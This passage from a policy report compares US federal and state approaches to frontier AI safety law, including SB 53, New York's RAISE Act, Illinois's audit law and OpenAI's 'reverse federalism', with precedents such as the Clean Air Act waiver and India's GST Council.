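Negligence law survives most proposals, but not completely. The FRONTIER Act's ban covers any "other requirement", much like the medical device law in *Riegel*, so negligence claims depend on the exception for generally applicable laws. Even with that exception, a developer could use Honda's argument from *Geier* if a jury held it liable for a choice that federal law had deliberately left open. Outside section 9, the bill also gives licensed verification organizations immunity from state lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims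 could sue these organizations only in federal court, and would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that willful misconduct, not just carelessness, caused death or serious injury.

### One alternative standard: the Clean Air Act

On car emissions, Congress compromised between a single national standard and a separate one for each state. The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles. Since 1967, however, California has been able to ask for a waiver, because it regulated exhaust before Congress did. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant the waiver unless it finds one of a few specified defects, such as that California had no reasonable basis for judging its standards at least as protective overall as the national ones. Since 1977, many other states have been able to choose California's standards instead of the national ones,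 but they must copy them exactly so that carmakers never face a third standard.

Congress could do the same for frontier AI. It could set national duties, let California exceed them, and let any other state adopt California's version unchanged. This would limit the country to two sets of rules and still let cautious states go further. It would also give California's legislature great influence over other states. For example, Illinois could keep its audit requirement only if California adopted the same one.

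The waiver's weakness is that it depends on federal permission. The EPA refused California a waiver for greenhouse gas standards in 2008 and granted it in 2009. The first Trump administration withdrew a later one in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In 2025 Congress revoked three waivers, including one for California's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent agency rules by simple majority in each chamber. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that the act did not cover waivers, but Republican senators went ahead. Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

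The same could happen to an AI law that let states exceed federal duties only with the Commerce Department's approval. If the statute gave states that right directly, Congress would have to amend it to take the right away, which would normally require 60 votes in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have yet to publish their text, and whether it makes stricter state rules depend on federal approval may matter as much to the states as the word "floor".

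### A temporary ban that became permanent

In October 1998 the Internet Tax Freedom Act stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access, and from taxing online trade more than once or more heavily than other trade. The ban was meant to last three years while a commission studied the problem, but the commission did not reach the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations. Congress extended the ban in 2001, let it lapse for about a year from late 2003, and renewed it in 2004 and 2007. After several shorter extensions, it made the ban permanent in 2016. States that already taxed internet access kept an exemption until 2020.

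A three-year ban on state rules for AI development could also be extended repeatedly. Developers would build their compliance programs around federal law and resist the ban's expiry. States would lose the staff and experience they need for enforcement. If Congress failed to agree on a permanent settlement, as it did over internet taxes, another extension would be the easiest choice.

But the ban on internet access taxes is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it covered a narrow, well-understood subject and voters saw the benefit on their monthly bills. AI safety obligations cost most voters nothing directly, and the 99–1 vote suggests that senators feared being seen to remove them. The ban's lapse in 2003 also shows that an expiry date can have an effect, since supporters of preemption must find a majority again at each renewal and opponents can demand concessions. Under the FRONTIER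 Act as introduced, states would instead have to persuade Congress to repeal it.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to continue but thinks the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Democrats will decide which bills get a vote, so a moratorium on state AI laws that imposes no federal duties has little chance of passing.

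Trump can still veto whatever passes, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this to push a Congress that wants heavy regulation towards lighter rules. A federal floor is particularly likely to be vetoed, because the White House wants Congress to displace state laws on AI development and a floor would leave the strictest of them in force. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that does not pass by early January expires with the old Congress, and its sponsors need to reintroduce it.

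A compromise might resemble the July bill more than either side's first choice. It would impose strict federal duties and preempt state laws only where they cover the same duties, and only once the federal duties begin. Democrats would get a national audit system, and developers would no longer face three overlapping state laws. But supporters of state regulation are under little pressure to accept a bad offer, because if Congress deadlocks, California, New York and Illinois keep their frontier laws and other states remain free to copy them.

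## How have US states aligned their AI safety laws without Congress?

While Congress debated whether to displace state laws on frontier AI, three states passed nearly identical ones. California wrote the text in 2025. New York had already passed a stricter bill, and rewrote it in March 2026 to match California's. Illinois followed in July with much the same text plus a requirement for a yearly outside audit. Nothing requires the three states to keep their laws alike, and none of the statutes refers to the other two.

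### California's text

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on September 29, 2025. The law requires large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, to publish a safety framework covering ten topics. These include how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, and how it protects model weights from theft. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but it can owe up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its framework.

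The framework deals only with catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The FRONTIER Act later used the same figures.

SB 53 also requires a public report with each new frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

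Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury.

### What New York gave up

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces that version. It went further than SB 53 in several ways:

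- It banned the release of any frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation.
- Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.
- Developers had to report thefts of weights, failures of important controls and unauthorized use before anyone got hurt, if the event showed an increased risk of such harm.
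- Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.
- The law covered any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models, whatever its revenue. It also covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that legislators amend it in the new year. They had good reason to agree because she could have vetoed it. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the first version, dropped all five provisions above, and took most of its wording from SB 53. Hochul signed it on March 27, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

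The change in what counts as an incident may matter more than the smaller fines. Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights but haven't yet used them to harm anyone. New York's first version would have required the developer to report the theft within 72 hours if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The current laws of all three states require a report only after the theft has led to death, injury or a catastrophe, when a warning is much less useful.

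Cooley also lists a yearly audit and whistleblower protection among the provisions New York gave up, but the bill the legislature passed contained neither. Cooley may have been working from an earlier draft. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that advocates pushed unsuccessfully for an audit requirement in the earlier laws.

The rewrite also strengthened New York's law in some ways. The state adopted California's lower threshold of 50 casualties, along with its requirements for a report with each new model and regular summaries of internal risks. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and added duties that California lacks, requiring large developers to disclose their main owners and help pay for the office that oversees them. That office can also write further reporting rules.

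Hochul didn't publicly explain why she wanted California's text. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, suggest that it seemed less likely to provoke the industry. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that New York's version applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no such limit. That could help New York in court if a company argued that the law unconstitutionally burdens interstate trade.

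### What Illinois added

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses California's definitions almost word for word, along with New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties. Its main addition is a requirement that large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028.

The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site without taking copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

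The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's framework and disclosure requirements, and whether its internal controls are sound. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer that follows a weak framework could still pass.

California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also credits Illinois with going beyond California by requiring one. California gives workers stronger protection in retaliation cases, because a worker who wins can recover legal fees, and the company must justify its actions by clear and convincing evidence once the worker shows that reporting contributed to the punishment. Both states' special protections cover only employees who work on safety incidents, but Illinois also amended its general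 whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of SB 315 in good faith.

The table compares the texts, including New York's first version.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, first version | New York, amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, or certain models trained from one | Same as California | Same as California |
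| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million training frontier models | Same as California | Same as California |
| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review yearly | Safety protocol: publish, implement and review yearly | Same as California, but "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
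| Outside audit | No | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | No; general state law may apply | Yes |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
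| Start date | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The maximum is small relative to the developers' revenue. A $1 million penalty would be 0.2% of one year's revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

### How an equivalence clause works

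All three laws now contain an equivalence clause, which lets a company satisfy a state duty by meeting a designated national standard. The clause works in four steps:

1. The state's regulator designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its incident-reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, though the reports needn't go to the state.
2. A developer tells the regulator that it intends to comply through the federal standard.
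3. As long as the developer meets that standard, the state treats it as complying with the state duty. If it falls short, it breaks state law, and the state's attorney general can sue.
4. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the federal standard no longer qualifies.

The federal standard doesn't have to be binding and can be a guidance document. For example, if a federal agency publishes voluntary guidance on reporting AI incidents and California designates it, a developer that chooses to comply through that guidance can owe California a penalty for not following it, even though no federal official could enforce it.

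In California and New York, the clause that lets a developer meet state requirements by following a federal rule covers only incident reports. New York's clause is limited to the law's subdivision on incidents, although Phillips-Robins and Singer describe it as if it covered the state's transparency requirements in general. A developer that used it would still need a safety framework under New York law and would have to send the state copies of its federal incident reports.

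Illinois's clause covers the whole act, but its conditions are harder to meet. The federal standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to Illinois's and require independent audits at least as strict, but it doesn't have to protect whistleblowers. A developer might therefore argue that complying with such a standard frees it from SB 315's duty to give workers an anonymous reporting channel.

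If a federal law left state laws in place and required yearly audits and incident reports within ten days, California could accept the federal reports, since its own deadline is 15 days. New York and Illinois probably couldn't, because their deadline is 72 hours. If Congress chose 72 hours instead, all three states could accept the reports. Illinois could accept the federal law in place of its entire act if the rest of the law was equivalent, while California and New York would still require their own frameworks.

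Congress has passed no such law, so the clauses have had little to apply to so far. They also don't let a developer satisfy one state's law by complying with another's. An incident report filed with California doesn't count in New York, even though the two states define an incident in the same words.

### Why OpenAI supports "reverse federalism"

OpenAI has embraced the copying of laws between states as a political strategy, which it calls "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, explains that states can pass similar laws to create a de facto national standard, which Congress can later adopt. He wants states to agree on safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warns that further additions would lead to "policy creep", and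 he thinks the federal government should handle highly technical reviews and national security risks.

He asks for whistleblower protection in federal law but doesn't include it in his list for the states, so by his standard New York's law lacks only the audit.

A company that would prefer a single federal law may still have good reasons to support matching state laws. Lehane told Politico, in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate anyway, so the question was what rules they would pass. Once a developer complies with California's law, complying with another state's copy requires little more than extra filings. The shared text also creates few new grounds for liability and gives Congress a model that the industry already knows.

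It also matters who has to approve a law. Lehane described governors as "incredibly important" and said that Newsom and Hochul worried that an overly strict law might lose their states AI business. His account is more direct evidence than most that competition for business influenced an AI law. It doesn't prove a race to the bottom, because he has an interest in presenting his lobbying as effective, and Newsom's office denied that any one stakeholder engineered the governor's decisions.

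Lehane modeled the plan on privacy law, where technology companies won near-identical statutes in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates widely saw those statutes as too favorable to the industry, particularly because they kept people from suing. Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode AI made a similar complaint about OpenAI, telling Politico that the company had tried to weaken SB 53 and had watered down New York's bill, largely by pressing Hochul to follow California. Calvin opposes OpenAI in these fights, and the company subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53.

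Yet OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audit requirement. Calvin had expected it to ask Illinois to drop the audit and said he was pleasantly surprised. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI's description of the bill as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". In an opinion piece for the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, the company called the result "reverse federalism in action". So the strategy doesn't always mean asking for the weakest available text. OpenAI may have decided that a predictable audit was worth accepting to keep Illinois's law close to those of the other two states, or that public distrust of AI had become the bigger problem.

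### One national standard or three state laws?

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to a common standard. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers of advanced models will operate in these three states as well as everywhere else. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that Illinois has added to "an emerging patchwork". They also describe New York's law as having a $100 million computing threshold and a 100-person harm threshold, but the March amendments had removed both. Their error illustrates the difficulty of keeping track of which version of each law applies.

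Davis Wright Tremaine has the better case on the safety work itself, because a developer can meet nearly all the substantive duties with one program. The developer would write its framework in the detail New York expects, report incidents within 72 hours, run the whistleblower channel that California and Illinois require and, from 2028, hire an auditor. I can find nothing in the three texts that would force a developer to break one law to obey another. California and Illinois also stop their cities from adding frontier AI rules.

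The paperwork is less uniform. A large developer must send summaries of internal risks to three regulators. It must also renew its ownership statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and pay a share of both states' administrative costs. This duplication costs little compared with testing a frontier model.

*America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*, from the Center for American Entrepreneurship, which speaks for startups, argues that auditors have no trusted evaluation framework to apply, so their findings would be inconsistent or even meaningless. This is a fair worry, since Illinois relies on "generally accepted auditing standards" in a field that has barely begun to write any. But a federal audit would face the same difficulty, so the objection doesn't count against state law in particular. The group also quotes the bill's lead sponsor in the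 Illinois House, Daniel Didech, who told NBC News that "the states shouldn't be doing this" and that a federal approach would be best, though he evidently thought a state law was better than waiting.

Calling the shared rules "national" is still an overstatement. All three states have Democratic governors, and Politico doubts that OpenAI can extend the plan far without Republicans. Legislators in Michigan and Utah introduced bills resembling SB 53, but the Utah bill stalled after federal pressure. A developer that sells nationwide has to follow the shared rules, much as carmakers follow California's, but no Utah official can enforce them for the state's residents.

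The laws could also diverge. New York's new office can require developers to publish more, for example about what happened after an incident. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. If California changed its definition of a frontier model, the definitions in New York and Illinois would stay the same until those states' legislatures changed them.

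### Did copying weaken the rules?

Aligning the states' laws clearly weakened New York's bill. Suppose a developer's tests find that a new model gives substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, and the developer's framework only commits its executives to weigh the risks against the benefits. Under the first version of New York's bill, the attorney general could have sued to block the release as an unreasonable risk. Under any of the three current laws, the developer could probably release the model if its executives weighed the risks and benefits and it published an honest summary of the results.

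Illinois's audit doesn't replace New York's ban, because the audit tests whether a company followed its own procedures, while the ban concerned how dangerous the model was. The ban's term "unreasonable" was vague, and New York would have needed experts who could challenge a developer's account of its own model. But even if the state had rarely used the ban, it might have made developers more cautious, because a court could have stopped a release.

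It's harder to say what would have happened if Hochul hadn't insisted on aligning New York's bill with California's SB 53. She could have vetoed the bill, as Newsom did with California's broader one in 2024. If the alternative was no law, copying SB 53's text gave New Yorkers more protection. But if she would have signed the original bill unchanged, they lost a good deal of protection.

Illinois's audit requirement raised the standard for national developers but not the minimum shared by all three states, which is still roughly that of SB 53. Neither California nor New York can punish a company for skipping an audit, and no other state's frontier law would preserve the requirement if Illinois repealed it. The audits could still help California and New York, because a published report that a developer had broken its framework would give their attorneys general evidence for their own cases.

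Aligning the state laws removed the only duty in New York's bill that could have stopped a dangerous release, but it also gave Illinois an established set of rules to which it could add an audit requirement that had failed elsewhere. That requirement would become part of the states' shared minimum only if New York and California copied it.

### Uniform acts and interstate compacts

States have firmer ways to align their laws, such as uniform acts. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states, drafts these model laws and asks every legislature to pass them. Its 1999 act on electronic signatures and contracts is in force in 49 states, while New York has its own law. Congress encouraged adoption in 2000 by letting states that enacted the uniform text replace much of the federal law on electronic signatures. Congress could make a similar offer on frontier AI by exempting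 state laws that follow an agreed text from preemption.

But a uniform act takes time. The commission normally debates a draft at two or more annual meetings before it asks any state to pass it, whereas SB 53's text went from California to Illinois in about nine months. A uniform act would give the states better drafting and a neutral author, which might attract Republican legislatures that won't copy California. Like any model law, though, it would leave each legislature free to change the text.

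An interstate compact could keep state AI safety laws aligned, because no member can rewrite it alone, and some compacts don't need Congress's consent. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a tax compact that Congress had never approved. The Court did so partly because each state could reject the commission's rules and leave whenever it wanted.

California, New York and Illinois could therefore probably agree on a shared reporting form or common audit standards without asking Congress. A compact that barred each state from amending its laws on its own would be harder to defend without Congress's consent, because it would remove the freedoms that the court relied on in 1978. Congress usually consents by passing legislation, which President Trump could veto.

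A joint commission with power to write rules may also be unable to override state statutes without Congress's approval. Most states belong to a compact that sets common standards for life insurance and similar products. One of its standards let insurers refuse to pay for a suicide within two years of the start of a policy, while a Colorado statute allowed only one year. In *Amica Life v. Wertz* (2020), Colorado's Supreme Court applied the statute, holding that the legislature couldn't let an interstate commission override state statutes when Congress hadn't approved the compact. A court could likewise reject an AI commission's rule that shortened a reporting deadline set by state statute.

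State legislators have also coordinated less formally. Connecticut state senator James Maroney led a bipartisan multistate working group on AI, whose members compared definitions and draft bills. Colorado's 2024 law shared much of its language with Maroney's bill, which failed in Connecticut that year. The group helped spread this language but could not stop Colorado from repealing the law.

### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

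Insurance regulators have got many more states to agree on AI. Their national association, the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. It describes how existing insurance law applies to AI and the written program regulators expect insurers to keep for managing the risks. By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, according to NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own insurance rules or guidance.

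The NAIC's model bulletin has crossed party lines, which the frontier laws have not. Its adopters include Arkansas, Oklahoma and West Virginia as well as Massachusetts and Washington. It spread quickly because an insurance commissioner can issue a bulletin without the legislature's approval. But 20 of the 24 states adopted it in 2024, the other four did so in 2025, and none joined in the first four months of 2026. The NAIC also doesn't certify that each state's version contains every element of the model.

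The commissioners are now working out how to check compliance. NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) records that 12 states had been testing a common set of questions about insurers' AI systems since March and comparing experiences nearly every week. Each state could add or change questions. The group planned to finish the document at the association's fall meeting.

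The commissioners have found it harder to agree on new legal duties. Hilton (2025), in *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*, reported that they were divided over whether to go beyond the bulletin and write a model law, which legislatures would have to pass. States are in an even weaker position to coordinate on frontier AI. Every state has an insurance regulator with long-established powers that a bulletin can interpret, but most have no official with authority over the companies that train frontier models, so they need a statute before their regulators have anything to coordinate.

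## How does India's GST Council reach common rules, and would its design suit AI?

Since 2016, India's national and state ministers have met in the Goods and Services Tax (GST) Council to agree on the rates and rules of a tax that both levels of government collect. The United States has no similar council in which the states and the federal government vote together on AI rules. American states can copy each other's AI laws, and their delegates can vote on model texts in bodies such as the Uniform Law Commission.

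### Why India needed a joint council

GST is a tax on what people buy. Each seller charges it and deducts the tax already paid to suppliers, so the final buyer bears the whole cost. Bansal, an official at the Council's secretariat, explains in *GST and Co-operative Federalism* that before GST, only the Union (the national government) could tax the manufacture of goods and the provision of services, and only the states could tax the sale of goods. Companies often paid tax on top of tax. Bansal describes the result as 31 fractured markets.

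Neither level could replace this system alone, so Parliament and the states amended the constitution. Article 246A now lets Parliament and every state legislature make GST laws, though only Parliament can tax sales between states. Under Article 254, Parliament's law usually prevails over a state's on a concurrent subject, but Article 246A applies regardless of that rule. The two levels therefore have to agree if they want their laws to match.

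An example with invented prices shows how they share the money. A factory in Tamil Nadu sells a phone to a shop in Karnataka for ₹10,000, and the shop sells it to a customer for ₹12,000. At a rate of 18%, the factory charges the shop ₹1,800 in tax and pays it to the Union, because the sale crosses a state border. The shop charges its customer ₹2,160 in tax, deducts the ₹1,800 and pays the remaining ₹360. The Union and Karnataka then settle up so that each gets ₹1,080. Tamil Nadu gets nothing, because the states' share of the tax goes to the state where the goods are consumed.

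A phone sold in Karnataka bears Karnataka's tax wherever it is made, so Tamil Nadu can't attract the factory by cutting its own GST rate. This removes one cause of a race to the bottom. An AI safety obligation that covers every developer selling in a state works the same way.

The Council grew out of a less formal body. Drabu (2023), in *The Goods and Services Tax Council*, writes that the Union finance minister set up a committee of state finance ministers in 1999 to discuss replacing the states' differing sales taxes. It became the Empowered Committee a year later and included every state from 2004. The states registered it as a society to make it less dependent on the Union. The Union announced plans for GST in 2007, but the tax didn't begin until July 2017. Drabu, who sat on the Council as finance minister of Jammu and Kashmir, writes that some states thought the Union had taken over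 a forum they used to lead.

### From proposal to law

Constitution of India's *Article 279A* allows the Council only to make recommendations, but they cover nearly everything about the tax, including rates, exemptions and model laws. A proposal usually goes through these steps:

1. Officials prepare it. A Law Committee drafts changes to the GST laws and rules, and a Fitment Committee works out which rate suits each product.
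2. If ministers disagree, the Council can appoint a smaller group of them to look for a compromise. A state finance minister often chairs it.
3. The full Council decides, by consensus if it can and by a vote if it can't.
4. To change a rate, the Union issues a notification for its half of the tax and each state issues one for the other half. No legislature has to vote, because the GST statutes already let governments set rates, up to a maximum, on the Council's recommendation.
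5. To change the statutes themselves, Parliament and the state legislatures must pass matching amendments.

On September 3, 2025, the Council replaced the four main GST rates with a standard rate of 18% and a lower rate of 5%, plus a special higher rate for a few goods (EY, *GST Council announces major rate rationalization and trade facilitation measures*, 2025). The Union issued its notifications on September 17, and most of the new rates applied from September 22, which was 19 days after the Council's decision (Annapoorna, *56th GST Council Meeting Highlights*, 2025).

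The Council can take years to reach an agreement, although it carries agreements out quickly. Preparation was already under way in 2022, when Business Standard's *Centre working on mechanism to resolve GST disputes with states* reported that a panel was due to propose changes to the rate bands.

### How the votes add up

The Council has 33 members. Two are Union ministers, who share one vote. The other 31 represent India's 28 states and the three territories with their own legislatures: Delhi, Puducherry, and Jammu and Kashmir.

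The Union has one-third of the weight and the states share the other two-thirds. If the states share it equally and all 31 vote, each has about 2.15%. A decision needs three-quarters, so if the Union votes in favor along with *s* states, the proposal passes when

1/3 + (2/3 × *s*/31) ≥ 3/4.

This means *s* must be at least 19.4, so the Union needs 20 states. With 20 it has 76.3% of the weight, but with 19 only 74.2%. Twelve states can therefore block the Union. The Union alone can block the states, because all 31 together have only 66.7%.

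The constitution does not specify that the states' votes are equal. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar (2018), in *Voting in the Goods and Services Tax Council of India*, call this open to interpretation and work out what would happen under other rules. One earlier proposal would have weighted states by their seats in the upper house of Parliament, where Uttar Pradesh has 31 and Sikkim has one.

| Voting rule, with all 31 states voting | Fewest states the Union needs | Fewest states that can block the Union |
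| --- | --- | --- |
| Union has one-third; states have equal weight | 20 | 12 |
| Union has one-quarter and a proposal needs more than three-quarters; states have equal weight | 21 | 11 |
| Union has one-third; states weighted by upper-house seats | 10 | 5 |

Bhattacherjee and Sarkar accept that the Union should have a veto, since it answers to a nationally elected house, but they prefer to cut its weight to the minimum a veto requires. As the table shows, this change would make little difference in practice. Weighting states by size would matter far more, because a few large states could pass or block a proposal.

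A later article in the *International Journal of Game Theory*, *Weighted voting procedure having a unique blocker*, studies the trade-off between these numbers. When states have equal weight, the number of states the Union needs and the number that can block it add up to one more than the number voting. With 31 states voting, if the Union needs 20, then 12 can block it, and if it needs 21, then 11 can. So a rule that requires the Union to win over more states also lets fewer states block it.

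A state that abstains can help the side it opposes, because each state's weight depends on how many states vote. In March 2018 the governing national alliance ran 21 of the Council's 31 states. If two of them had joined the opposition in voting against a Union proposal, only 19 states would have supported it and it would have failed. If those two had abstained instead, the support of 19 of the 29 states voting would have been enough to pass it.

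The example also shows how much the states' power depends on elections. With all 21 allied states behind it, the Union could have passed any proposal in 2018 despite opposition from the other states. In May 2026 the alliance led by the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) won elections in Assam, Puducherry and West Bengal. Surabhi (2026), in *With state elections over, GST Council to get a new look*, expected this to increase support for the Union in the Council. The formal right of 12 states to block a proposal protects states from the Union only if at least 12 of them are willing to oppose it.

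### How the Council decides in practice

RGICS's *GST and Federal India* finds that, despite strong differences between members, the Council held no votes for its first three years, until its 38th meeting in December 2019. Civilsdaily, an exam-preparation site, dates the first vote to December 18. It was about lotteries. The Council had set a lower tax rate for state-run lotteries when the tickets were sold within the state. Kerala, which earns a lot from its lottery, wanted to keep the lower rate, but the majority chose a single rate of 28%.

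Ministers settled hundreds of questions by consensus, looking for the "sense of the house". Drabu wrote in 2023 that the Council had never voted, but this seems to be a mistake. Drabu also writes that, until at least 2019, a minister's position often depended more on the state's industries than on party, and ministers from the same party disagreed.

The Council had to compromise to reach consensus. Drabu says it settled on five rate bands when three would have been ideal, and made concessions to regional businesses and religious customs. Members also found it easier to agree on cuts than on increases. The Council says it had cut the number of items in the 28% band from 226 to 37 by early 2023. Bansal puts the average GST rate at 11.4%, although a government committee had estimated that 15.3% would keep revenue at its old level. Bansal fairly presents the difference as savings for the public,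 but it also means governments collected less than they might have. The Council keeps any one state from undercutting the others, but nothing prevents the states from agreeing to lower the common standard.

The states joined partly because the Union promised to protect their revenue. For five years, it guaranteed each state 14% annual growth over what the taxes replaced by GST had raised in 2015–16. A state that had raised ₹100 billion that year was guaranteed ₹148 billion in 2018–19, so if it collected only ₹120 billion, the Union owed it ₹28 billion. The Union funded these payments with an extra levy on luxuries and goods such as tobacco.

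The pandemic made the promise much more expensive, because revenue fell while the guaranteed amount kept growing. TaxGuru, a tax website, reports that Punjab, Kerala and several other states said the Union owed them ₹500 billion and objected to being told to borrow instead. The Union eventually borrowed ₹1.1 trillion in 2020–21 and ₹1.59 trillion in 2021–22 and passed the money on to the states. It also extended the levy to March 2026, mostly to repay the loans. Bansal notes that all the states agreed to the final arrangement but omits the months of argument that preceded it.

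No state left the system after the compensation guarantee ended in June 2022. Compensation seems to have been necessary to get the states to join, but other things keep them in.

Surabhi writes that the Council normally meets every quarter, but after September 2025 it did not meet again until October 8, 2026. At that meeting it kept the rates and simplified procedures such as registration and refunds, according to The Sentinel's *Goods and Services Tax Council retains rates, unveils major reforms for businesses* (2026). A 13-month gap does little harm when tax rates are settled, but it would be a more serious problem for a body that had to react to new AI models.

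### What holds the system together if recommendations don't bind?

The Supreme Court addressed the Council's legal power in *Union of India v. Mohit Minerals* (May 19, 2022). Importers had bought goods from foreign sellers who arranged the shipping. The importers paid GST on the full value of the goods, including freight, and the government then charged them GST on the freight again. The Court struck down the second charge.

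The government had argued that the Council's recommendations bind both legislatures and governments, but the Court held that they have only "persuasive value" for Parliament and the state legislatures. As Outlook Business' *After Supreme Court Verdict On GST* reports, Justice D.Y. Chandrachud reasoned that a three-quarters majority can make a recommendation over some members' objections, that the votes are unequal, and that different parties may govern the Union and the states.

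Bansal calls these remarks incidental and says the judgment changed nothing fundamental. Drabu goes further and argues that the Council's members can't individually go against decisions they made together. Drabu may be right about politics, but the Court's reading fits the constitution better, because Article 279A uses the word "recommendations" and Article 246A gives the lawmaking power to the legislatures.

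Still, Bansal is right that a recommendation often matters more in practice than the word suggests. The GST statutes require one for many government decisions, so a state finance minister can't announce a lower rate without one unless the state legislature first amends its own law.

It would also have good reasons not to. Suppose Karnataka cut its half of the tax on the phone from 9% to 5%. It would collect ₹600 instead of ₹1,080. The shop would owe ₹1,680 in total but would already have paid the factory ₹1,800 in tax, leaving ₹120 of credit it couldn't use on that sale. Companies would have to reprogram their invoices for one state, and the shared computer system would need an exception. The state would immediately lose money and annoy businesses, and the cut wouldn't attract any factories.

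The constitution also requires the Council to set up a way to settle disputes between governments over its recommendations, but it apparently never has. In 2022, Business Standard reported that the finance ministry was working on one. LawLex, a law blog, describes the mechanism as underdeveloped. The GST Appellate Tribunal is a separate body that hears appeals from taxpayers. According to KlickonGSTWorld's *Recommendations of the 56th Meeting of the GST Council*, the tribunal was expected to start work in late 2025.

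The states may not have wanted a strong body to settle disputes. In 2010 a member of Parliament asked the government whether the states' own committee had urged it to drop both the joint council and the dispute body (Lok Sabha, *Constitutional Amendment in GST*, 2010). An earlier version of the amendment that created the Council said only that the Council "may decide" how to resolve disputes (Law and Other Things, *Constitutional Issues under the GST Amendment*). The final text says it "shall" set up a mechanism, but gives no deadline. A state can also sue the Union in the Supreme Court, though governments rarely used that route until recently (Vakil, *The Adjudication of Federal Disputes*, 2023).

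### How India divides AI policy between the Union and the states

India has no general AI statute. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), sets out voluntary principles and proposes new institutions. PIB, the government's press office, lists three: an AI Governance Group, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee, and an AI Safety Institute.

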